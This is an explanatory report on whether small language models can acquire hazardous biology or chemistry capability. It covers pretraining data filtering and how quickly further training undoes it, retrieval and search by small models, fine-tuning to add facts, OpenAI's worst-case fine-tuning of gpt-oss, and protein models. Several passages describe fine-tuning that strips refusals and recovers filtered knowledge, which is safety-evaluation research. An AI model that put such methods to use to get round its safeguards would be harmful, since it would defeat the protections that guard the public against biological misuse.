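Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a model whose size they did not disclose. The model's accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly. The researchers did not test whether further training would reverse the effect.

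Chen and colleagues' comparison of filters shows that accuracy on sample documents can be a poor guide to how well a filter works. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents was a large model given written instructions. When they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the WMDP questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

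The filter used for OpenAI's gpt-oss appears to have been ineffective. From these mixed results, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic. But removing a whole field also removes knowledge that students and doctors need. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether a model could work out hazardous information from the harmless texts that remain.

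Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that public experiments of this kind are rare because they are expensive. The computing contract for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000. She also says that companies with the money reveal little about their training data. Outsiders can therefore rarely check what those companies have done.

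#### Documents that slip through

The main technical criticism is that filters mislabel documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the word list in *Deep Ignorance* discards many harmless documents to catch the relevant ones, and that a cheaper or more selective filter would miss some relevant ones. To see how much such misses matter, they trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. The models' Spanish improved sharply when even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter.

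An alternative to filtering reserves some of a model's parameters for the unwanted subject. Documents labelled as belonging to that subject can change only the reserved parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. Documents on the subject that the labelling missed also tend to change mostly these parameters, so zeroing them removes much of what the model learned from those documents. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

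Anthropic later tested a related design with a separate module for each hazardous field, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at every size and resisted retraining about equally well. A developer could therefore train one model, release it openly without the module, and keep the complete version for approved users.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead made the filter more precise. A page about cheese may contain one sentence on food poisoning, and their method removes the relevant words but keeps the rest of the page. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which are too small to have measurable knowledge of hazardous biology, so they removed medical knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

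The largest model trained with individual medical words removed was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models. The models trained without medical words scored close to chance on two medical exams. When asked health questions, they could repeat medical terms from the question but almost always used them wrongly. A sufficiently thorough filter might therefore also impair a model's ability to understand medical documents, but Rathi and Radford did not test that.

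Researchers have since applied the method beyond language, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines it in models of biological sequences.

#### How long the ignorance lasts

Later studies disagree widely about how much further training is needed to undo filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine as a stand-in, with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Its largest filtered model needed further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

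| Study | Model size | Subject removed | Test of recovery | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | Answering WMDP-Bio questions | Still resistant after 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Predicting biology text | Recovered after 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Predicting medical papers | Recovered after 0.1 million tokens |

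Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies tested recovery. Glarou and Jaggi's models had trained on educational web pages, and a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and common phrases, but it needs particular facts to answer exam questions. Some of their models caught up on predicting papers while still trailing on medical questions, which gives this explanation some support. The studies also removed different subjects and used different training texts, so we can't tell from the table how durability depends on model size.

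Glarou and Jaggi's main contribution was a method that makes a model slower to learn the medical knowledge filtered out of its training data. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting a sample of the removed medical documents. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The method slightly reduced general ability, with a larger loss in biology, the subject closest to medicine. However, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the text the model originally trained on, and every safeguard they tested eventually failed.

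The advantage from this added training grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. When filtering was used alone, the number of tokens needed to undo it fell slightly as models grew, from 130,000 to 100,000. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might become less effective in much more capable models, which could learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses or from a handful of examples that a search tool places in their input.

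## Does giving a small model documents to search make up for what it does not know?

Searchable documents make up for much of what a small model does not know when a question has a definite answer that fits in a short passage. They help less when the model has to calculate with what it finds or ignore irrelevant text. Small models trained specifically to search do far better than ordinary ones, but nobody has properly tested how much a lack of background knowledge limits their performance.

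### The steps of a search

Suppose a patient asks whether grapefruit juice is safe with their cholesterol tablets. A complete answer takes six steps:

1. Work out what to ask. Grapefruit affects some cholesterol drugs much more than others, so the search needs the drug's name. Someone who knows that the juice blocks an enzyme that breaks down the drug can also search for that enzyme.
2. Find sources, such as the drug's leaflet and trials in volunteers.
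3. Judge them. A trial that used several glasses of concentrated juice a day says little about one small glass at breakfast.
4. Read them correctly. If juice triples the amount of drug in the blood, it does not necessarily triple the chance of side effects.
5. Combine them. The drug, the dose and the amount of juice all matter, and no single document may cover all three.
6. Notice what is missing. The patient may also take an antibiotic that blocks the same enzyme, which a page about grapefruit need not mention.

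Background knowledge matters most for working out what to ask, judging sources and noticing gaps. Finding sources takes less knowledge, because a search engine can find them given the right search terms. Reading sources and combining their information takes some knowledge and a lot of reasoning. A model can still understand a plain statement about a subject it knows little about, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did when the passage they were given contained the answer.

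### Reading a passage that contains the answer

BioASQ is an annual competition in answering biomedical questions. In one part, the organisers supply relevant papers, so entrants do not have to find them. Stachura, Konieczna and Nowak entered both small open models and commercial ones (*Are Smaller Open-Weight LLMs Closing the Gap to Proprietary Models*, 2025). In the third round, Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 59.6% on questions that asked for a list, against 61.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Five small open models scored 63.3% when their answers were combined.

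On short factual questions, entrants could offer up to five answers. Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 each put the right answer first 40% of the time, but GPT-4.1 included it among its answers 65% of the time, compared with 45% for Phi-4. These rounds were small, though, and on the yes-or-no questions a single answer separated first place from thirtieth.

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) reported much worse results on general questions. A 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had previously failed, even when given a passage that contained the answer. When the model had answered a question correctly without the passage, adding it made the answer wrong 42% of the time.

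This test probably understates what small models can do. Pandey found the passages by searching a 2% sample of Wikipedia for the wording of each answer, but a passage can mention a name or a year without answering the question. The method implied that the sample held answers to three-quarters of the questions, which is unlikely for such a small sample. The scoring also required an exact match, and looser scoring raised the result from 14.6% to about 21%.

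*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) checked more carefully whether the passages were useful. It used 100 medical research questions, answerable with yes, no or maybe, for which a language model judged that the retrieved abstracts held enough information. Whether abstracts from a keyword search helped depended more on model family than on size. With them, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 41% to 58% and Llama 3.1 70B from 41% to 66%, while Qwen 2.5 7B went from 41% to 38% and Qwen 2.5 72B from 38% to 35%.

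The researchers then mixed 20 unrelated documents with the useful ones. All five models scored lower than they had with no documents, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 66% to 26%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the result suggests that large models as well as small ones had trouble picking out the relevant text.

### Documents from an automatic search

In many experiments, a separate program searches a collection for texts that resemble the question and gives the model the top few. The model does not choose what to look for. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement on 1,932 chemistry questions. The table compares its averages with the results of Nourbakhsh and colleagues on medical exam questions, using whichever of four document collections worked best for each model. The two studies used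 different versions of Mistral 7B.

| Model | Chemistry, no documents | Chemistry, with documents | Medical exams, no documents | Medical exams, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.2 | 22.1 | 75.7 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.4 | 30.7 | 82.8 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.2 | 37.7 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 50.7 | not tested | not tested |

In chemistry, the 8-billion-parameter Llama with documents matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama without them. But the larger model gained slightly more from the documents, so the gap did not close. In medicine, the small models did worse with documents. They already answered at least three-quarters of the exam questions correctly, so the documents had less to add and could still distract them.

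The chemistry results also varied by type of question. On college-level multiple-choice questions, the smaller Llama's score rose from 42.9% to 52.2% with documents, while the score of the larger one, which already knew more, fell slightly from 62.4% to 61.1%. On calculations, the smaller model's score rose only from 3.3% to 3.6%, while the larger one's rose from 6.0% to 13.6%. The documents seem to have given the small model facts but not the ability to use them in calculations. Zhong and colleagues likewise suggest that larger models understand retrieved documents better.

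*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found a similar pattern in models with 1 billion parameters or fewer. Retrieval helped mostly when it supplied one concrete item, such as a year or a name, and helped little with school mathematics.

Other studies report larger benefits for weaker models. In *IRB* (2026), a test of factual accuracy, without retrieval the best model scored nearly four times as high as the worst, and retrieval narrowed the gap considerably. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) found that retrieval raised a Gemma 4 model's score on fusion physics questions from 34.7 to about 49, while the stronger GPT-5.4 stayed between 63 and 65.

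These gains depend on the search finding the right text. In *IRB*, GPT-4.1 mini answered 71.8% of questions correctly when the search returned the right documents and 38.4% when it did not.

#### How much knowledge does finding documents take?

Finding one relevant paper is much easier than finding them all. In *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B*, Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026) tested search methods on questions from the previous year's BioASQ competition. The top 100 results of a keyword search included at least one relevant paper for 95% of questions, but only 37% of the relevant papers on average. A 20-billion-parameter model trained to search in several rounds raised that share to 45%. Both methods therefore missed more than half of the relevant papers on average, and a user could not have told this from the results.

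Ribeiro and colleagues also tried a search method that uses a model's background knowledge. A language model drafts a plausible answer, and the program looks for papers that resemble the draft. This did about as well as a plain keyword search in one round of the 2026 competition and worse in another. In chemistry, *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) found that general-purpose search software outperformed software trained on chemical texts.

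Specialised knowledge therefore gave the search programs no clear advantage. But experts write the BioASQ questions, which already contain the technical terms a search needs. A beginner might ask about "cholesterol tablets" instead, and these experiments do not show whether a small model could supply the missing terms.

### Models that run their own searches

Some small models now write their own search queries and use the results to write the next ones. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this and to write long answers with citations. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of health questions for which language models grade the answers against written criteria.

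| System | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Original 8-billion-parameter model, one automatic search | 16.5 |
| Original model, running its own searches | 5.9 |
| After training on examples of good searches | 38.1 |
| After further training with graded answers | 52.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (100 questions only) | 53.8 |

The original model did worse when it ran its own searches than when a program did one search for it. After training, it nearly matched a leading commercial service of the time, but it scored higher on questions about scientific literature, with 88.3 against the service's 79.6. Each literature question cost about $0.002 to answer, compared with $1.80 for the service.

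Training did not change the model's size, so the original's main weakness was a lack of skill in searching and writing. Some of the gain may have come from facts the model picked up in training, or from learning the style of answer that graders reward. Training took 27,000 hours of graphics-card time, but anyone can now download the trained model.

Shao and colleagues also built a harder medical task, in which a model must gather evidence on whether a therapy could suit people with particular disease-causing genetic variants. Their model matched or beat commercial research services on it. The task is closer to real research than an exam question, although it specifies what evidence to look for.

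Even smaller models can search well. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 69.9 on GAIA, a test of general questions that require several steps and tools. Its developers report that it matched or beat many larger research systems.

Search helps less on very difficult academic questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, Google DeepMind reports that a search tool raised Gemma 4 26B's score from 8.7% to 17.2% and Gemma 4 31B's from 19.5% to 26.5%. Even with search, the 26B model scored below the 31B model without it.

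#### What a simulated shop can show

A model that runs its own searches has to operate software reliably over many steps. τ2-bench tests this by having the model act as a customer service agent, which means talking to a simulated customer, looking up and changing records, and following the company's rules. On the retail version, Google DeepMind reports on its release page that the smallest Gemma 4 model scored 29.4% and the 31-billion-parameter one scored 86.4%, compared with 6.6% for Gemma 3 27B from the year before.

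For the two smallest models, the table uses the scores from the later technical report, which are somewhat higher. The last column shows scores on a test where the model must pick out one of eight similar items from a text of about 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel.

| Model | Total parameters | Shop | Airline | Telephone company | Long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 6.6% | 39.0% | 3.1% | 13.5% |
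| Gemma 4 E2B | 5 billion | 34.6% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 67.1% | 52.0% | 18.4% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 77.6% | 75.0% | 54.4% | 43.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | 85.5% | 76.0% | 43.0% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 86.4% | 75.0% | 69.3% | 66.4% |

The improvement is real, but the shop scores probably exaggerate it. Gemma 3 27B scored 39% on the airline version, more than the smallest Gemma 4. The models with 8 billion parameters or fewer also remained weak on the telephone company's tasks and on long texts, which matters if a model has to work through many papers.

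A shop's database also differs from scientific literature. It holds one correct record for each order, the company supplies the rules, and the customer knows what they want. Papers contradict each other, leave out failed experiments and use different names for the same thing, and a model searching them has to judge whether each study was well designed. A high score shows that a model can use a search tool without losing track of its task, but not that it can tell good evidence from bad.

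### Separating ignorance from small size

Comparing small models with large ones cannot separate the effects of knowledge and reasoning. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large models. They called for researchers to compare models that know a field with models that do not, on complex real-world tasks where both can retrieve documents.

In the closest experiment so far, *Knowledgeless Language Models* (July 2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same text, but for one model in each pair they replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders. On one test of recall, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders answered 2.1% of questions correctly, compared with 27.3% for the model trained on the original text.

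When both models could search Wikipedia, the less knowledgeable model did better than its ordinary twin. It scored 44.9% on a set of questions that people had typed into Google, compared with 38.2% for the twin. It searched for 56% of the questions, while the twin searched for 41%, and it gave fewer answers that the documents did not support. The twin's extra knowledge may have been a disadvantage, because the twin more often answered from unreliable memory.

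This is good evidence that a model can look up a fact it has not learned. But the questions were general trivia, and a single passage could answer many of them. The method also removed names and left most concepts in place, so the model could still learn what an enzyme does. A model trained on no text about a field also lacks the field's concepts and vocabulary, which a searcher needs to work out what to look for and to notice gaps.

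No study seems to have made the comparison that Casper and colleagues wanted yet. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (October 2026) used questions about an invented world that no model could know. Without documents, a larger model did no better than a smaller one, and retrieval greatly improved the answers. But neither model had prior knowledge of that world, so the study could not show what such knowledge would have added.

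### Could the person search without the model?

O'Brien and colleagues object that someone who can find a document can also read it. This is convincing when the person needs a single fact. For example, a patient who finds the leaflet for their tablets can read the warning about grapefruit as easily as a model can.

The objection is weaker when there is a lot to read. At 200 words a minute, a person would need 25 hours to read fifty papers of 6,000 words each, and a model could process them much faster. It could also translate papers and explain unfamiliar terms. The results for *DR Tulu* suggest that a trained 8-billion-parameter model can write a useful summary from many sources, a task that takes a person far longer than finding one page.

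However, online translation and commercial research services already do much of this work, so the small model's main advantages are privacy and low cost. *DR Tulu* loses some of that privacy because it sends its searches to outside companies. A fully offline model avoids this, but its user must choose the documents in advance, which takes some knowledge of the field.

None of these experiments compared a person using a model with a person searching alone, so they do not measure uplift. An expert would probably mainly save time. A beginner needs more help, but is less able to tell when a fluent summary is based on the wrong documents.

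## Does further training on a field's texts make up for it?

Further training can add facts to a small model, but it takes a lot of text, and the model often cannot reason with what it has learned. Training a model to comply, or to use knowledge it already has, is much faster. Medical training has typically raised small models' exam scores by 2 to 10 percentage points, but newer general models of similar size have still outscored the medically trained ones. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology, most of the improvement came from compliance and web browsing.

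### Three effects of training

Further training on a field's texts makes up for missing knowledge only if the model learns new facts, and a higher test score alone does not show that it has. Suppose a hospital trains a small model further on pharmacology texts, and the model's score on a pharmacology test rises. The model may have learned new facts, become better at using facts it already stored, or stopped refusing questions about overdoses.

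Making a model comply usually takes little training, because it changes how the model responds rather than what it knows. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, its refusal rate fell almost to zero and its scores on general tests stayed about the same.

Training can also draw out knowledge that a model has but does not reliably use. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated this effect from learning new facts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. When training could change only one type of component, the model learned how to answer and got 95% of the familiar questions right, but only 1% of the unfamiliar ones. When training could change all the weights, the model also got 95% of the unfamiliar questions right.

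### Why new facts take longer

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested which facts a version of Google's PaLM 2 could already recall, then trained it on mixtures of familiar and new facts. The model learned the new facts much more slowly. It scored highest on other questions when it had learned most of the familiar facts but few of the new ones, and its scores fell with further training.

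The damage was greatest in a copy trained only on unknown facts. Partway through training, it still correctly answered 96% of the questions that the original model had always got right, but once it had learned all the new facts, it correctly answered only 56%. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire most of their facts in the original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts more efficiently.

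Further training is slow partly because a model usually gives an answer even when it lacks the relevant fact. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models start giving confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people as soon as they learn facts about familiar ones. Later training has to undo these wrong answers before the model can learn the new facts, and meanwhile it damages existing knowledge. Mixing old facts into the new training text only partly prevented the damage.

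Kaplan and colleagues reduced how much a model forgets when it is trained on new facts, which improves the outlook for small models. After ordinary training, their model's accuracy on other facts it had known fell from 93% to 78%. When they discouraged the model from drifting away from its earlier answers, accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.

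They also tested whether new facts pushed out old ones because the model had run out of room. Adding invented places with realistic names damaged the model's knowledge of real places, and the damage grew as they added more. Adding places named with random codes caused almost no damage, even after a million new facts. The damage therefore came from confusion between similar names, not a lack of room, which fits the earlier estimate that a small model has room for a specialist literature.

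### Remembering a fact and using it

A model can recite a new fact and still be unable to reason with it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught biomedical facts to six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models recalled at most 5% of the facts before training and about 99% afterwards, but they correctly answered only 8% to 18% of questions that required them to link two of the facts.

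A model might learn that grapefruit juice blocks a certain enzyme and that this enzyme breaks down a certain drug, but fail to say which drug the juice affects. Dai and colleagues found that the facts were often present in the model but not where its reasoning could use them. Copying the relevant internal signal to the best place at least doubled accuracy on two-step questions like this, and raised it up to sixfold in some models. This was a diagnostic test, not a practical fix, but a training method based on it nearly doubled one model's accuracy on these questions.

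Hou and An (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it copy examples. Their method matched ordinary fine-tuning on simple recall and did much better on questions that required inference or combining information from several documents.

Models also forget facts as they learn new ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, one after another, in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* By the end, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts if the training text had repeated each fact in nearly the same words, compared with 46% if the text had presented each fact in many different ways. The model scored 91% without this training when the relevant fact was placed in its input, although the marking was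 more lenient.

In *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training a small model on short passages worked as well as giving it the passages to read. The 7-billion-parameter model could answer 31% of questions about 200 encyclopaedia passages from memory. After training on rewritten versions, it could answer 91%, the same as when it was given the passages. But this took 120 million tokens of rewritten text, about 4,000 times as much as the original. On long documents, training on 350 times as much text as the original raised another small model's score only from 39% to 57%.

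These ratios suggest that teaching a whole field this way would take a lot of text. Expanding the specialist biology papers in *Deep Ignorance* by a factor of 4,000 would produce about 600 billion tokens, more than O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their models from scratch. This probably overestimates the text needed, because papers in one field repeat each other, and in Tang and colleagues' experiment the score reached 88% with less than a fifth of the text. The filtered models' resistance to two passes through the biology papers may therefore be weak evidence of how they would respond to much longer training.

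Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which can pass on both facts and ways of reasoning.

### What medical training has achieved

Most of the careful comparisons of specialised and general models come from medicine. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 medical models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and the general models they were built from. Twelve of the 13 beat their base model on average, and the exception seems to have had faulty weights. The table shows average scores on eight tests for a few of the models.

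| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | General | 44.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | Medical, built on Gemma 3 4B | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 51.5% |
| BioMed-R1 8B | Medical, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 61.3% |
| Qwen3 4B (thinking version) | General | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | General | 66.0% |

BioMed-R1 gained about 10 points from medical training, the most of any model in the comparison, but still scored below a general model half its size. Someone who wanted a small model for medical questions would have done better to download a newer general one than to train an older one.

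#### Gains that shrink under fair comparison

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the benefits of medical training. Some had not compared a medical model with its own base model. Others had used the same instructions for both models, although different models work best with different wording, and none had checked whether the differences could be due to chance.

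Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical models with their base models, chose the best instructions for each, and tested for statistical significance. Half the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and the rest had 70 billion. On questions about patients' notes, the medical models did better than their base models in 27% of comparisons, equally well in 17% and worse in 57%. In an earlier version of the study, which used exam-style questions and seven of the models, they did better in only 12% of comparisons and worse in 38%. When the researchers trained both models in each pair on the exam questions, the medical models scored only 1.6% higher on average.

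These results look much worse than those of the 2026 comparison, which covered newer medical models, many of them trained to reason through a problem. But some of those models may also have been trained on the question sets used in the tests. Jeong and colleagues left the Med42 models out of their exam comparison because the models' developers had trained them on the same question sets. One Med42 model is among the twelve that beat their base models in the 2026 comparison.

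In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) compared Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, a version further trained on medical data, under matched conditions. MedGemma answered 53.3% of 1,273 medical exam questions correctly, against 46.4% for Gemma, a statistically significant difference. Supplying passages from a collection of exam explanations did not significantly change either model's accuracy.

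Buskila takes this as evidence that knowledge stored in the weights is valuable. However, *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) notes that MedGemma's developers did not continue its pretraining on medical text, whereas the developers of Intern-S1, a science model, continued its pretraining with 5 trillion tokens. MedGemma's gain must have come from other kinds of medical training, which may have drawn out existing knowledge as much as added to it.

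The advantage also depends on the task. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of medical reviews. MedGemma did better than Gemma from memory, but the two did not differ significantly when both could read the reviewed studies. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, an 8-billion-parameter medical model, understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart. Yet the same model scored 6 points higher than its base in the 2026 comparison of exam scores.

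Very small models may learn a field's language without learning its facts. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a model with fewer than a billion parameters that was further trained on 1.26 billion tokens of medical text. Its perplexity on such text fell by half, but its score on a four-choice medical exam rose only from 26.5% to 26.7%, barely above chance. This supports the earlier suspicion about the results of Glarou and Jaggi, who treated the ability to predict medical papers as a sign that medical knowledge had returned.

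#### Small specialists against larger models

Some specialised small models have competed with much larger general ones. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) trained general models further on German medical text, then merged them with other versions. This made a 7-billion-parameter model about 3.5 times as likely to beat a 24-billion-parameter general one in direct comparisons, but the smaller model also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

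In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, reviewers compared the factual accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter medical model and GPT-4o. They preferred the medical model in 35% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%. The team that ran the study had also built the medical model. The task was to extract information from clinical text, so the result mostly shows that a small model can become good at reading texts in its field.

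Similar direct comparisons seem to be rare in chemistry. Two science models scored low on WMDP in *SciTrust 2.0*, so a scientific label does not guarantee knowledge. Their scores do not show what the scientific training added.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Unlike the medical developers, who wanted useful products, Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss. They published their results on 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

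Wallace and colleagues worked on the 120-billion-parameter version and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which most attackers would not have. They trained one copy only to comply with requests, and a second copy also on biology tasks with a web browser, so that it learned to combine searching with reasoning. They note that assembling the training data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

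The main comparison was with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold in biology. The biology-trained copy scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It did well on written questions but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model scored below the median expert's 42% on a test with published procedures. For another test, scientists with doctorates wrote up procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. Every model scored below 36.4% on that test, the cutoff for the top fifth of twelve experts.

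SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more sets of questions. On average, the trained copy scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading Chinese open-weight model that could also browse the web. The model card, which also covers SecureBio's longer tasks and manual testing, rates the copy below o3 in reliability and depth. It says the comparison with DeepSeek is less certain because of the browsing software used with that model.

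#### What the training added

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to compliance and browsing. Their cybersecurity results support this, since the original model never refused those tasks, browsing rarely helped with them, and the extra training brought little improvement.

The study cannot show how much the biology training added by itself. The copy trained only to comply helps isolate the effect of refusals, but the other copy was trained on biology and browsing in the same run. A higher score could come from knowing more biology, searching better, or reasoning better about what it found. Separating these effects would require one copy trained on the biology tasks without a browser and another trained to browse without the biology.

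The study also did not test whether large amounts of specialist text would teach the model new facts. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might have increased the model's abilities further. The study therefore tested what a well-funded attacker could do with knowledge mostly already in the model.

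A comparison of two OpenAI models gives indirect evidence on whether further training helps. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related text in the original training data for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini. The two models had similar general ability and, once both complied with requests, did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

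That inference is weak because the models may have differed in other ways that hid a deficit. Halving a collection also leaves many of its facts in place, because several documents often state the same fact. *Deep Ignorance* removed most of the relevant text, and its models did show a deficit.

#### How the comparison with rivals leans

Wallace and colleagues did not give the same training to the other open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which would probably have scored higher with it. The comparison therefore overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. Even with this advantage, gpt-oss was only slightly ahead on some tests and level on others, so the bias strengthens the conclusion that releasing it added little marginal risk.

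It does not strengthen any conclusion about absolute risk. If training and browsing would have improved the rivals too, the most capable open models of the time were more dangerous than their scores suggested. The comparison with o3 is better evidence of absolute risk, but OpenAI itself judged o3 to be below the threshold. It had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

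#### The release decision and the smaller model

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the specially trained copies did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Outside reviewers, including SecureBio and the evaluation group METR, had made 22 recommendations about the methods, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as most urgent. The test results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Wallace and colleagues call the added harm from the release "limited".

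OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b at the same time. It has 21 billion parameters and can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so only it counts as small, but the worst-case tests covered only the larger model. The table compares the two models on general tests, using OpenAI's figures for their highest reasoning setting.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 71.5% | 80.1% |
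| GPQA Diamond, with tools | 74.2% | 80.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 10.9% | 14.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 17.3% | 19.0% |
| HealthBench | 42.5% | 57.6% |

The 20-billion-parameter model scored lower than the larger one on every test, so if the larger one stayed below High after special training, the smaller one probably would have too. But tools narrowed the gap on both science tests, by more than half on Humanity's Last Exam, so training with a browser might have helped the smaller model more. Nobody can tell from these scores how well it would have done on the biology tests.

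Wallace and colleagues warned that if AI kept improving at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High threshold. They called for better safeguards against harmful retraining and for defences outside the models. Gemma 4 31B has since scored higher than gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond with about a quarter as many parameters, but that test does not measure how much a model helps novices, so the score is not evidence that Gemma has reached High.

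## Are small models built for biology or chemistry an exception?

Small models built for biology or chemistry are an exception to the rule that small models know little, but each only within a narrow field. They are also harder to misuse than a chatbot, because using them usually takes an expert to run them and a laboratory to check the results. Large language models have begun to do some of the expert's work, but no published test appears to show a small language model doing so.

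### Models of sequences

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Biologists write it as a string, using a different letter for each of the 20 common types of amino acid, and write a genome as a string using only four different letters. A protein language model learns from millions of protein strings, usually by predicting hidden letters. It learns no English, so it produces a sequence or a score and cannot answer a question or explain a procedure.

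These scores are useful because evolution has removed most versions of a protein that do not work. If a model assigns a very low probability to a changed letter, the change has probably damaged the protein. A doctor studying an inherited disease could use the scores to guess which of a patient's mutations is causing it.

Chemistry has similar models, which propose molecules that might bind to a chosen protein and so become drugs. Almost half of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, were for protein engineering or small-molecule design. However, tests of misuse have focused on protein and genome models, and much less is known about the chemical ones.

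Most models in the survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. ESM-2, the protein model that other developers most often build on, has a 650-million-parameter version that takes 1.3 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Evo 2, a genome model, comes in versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, so only the first counts as small.

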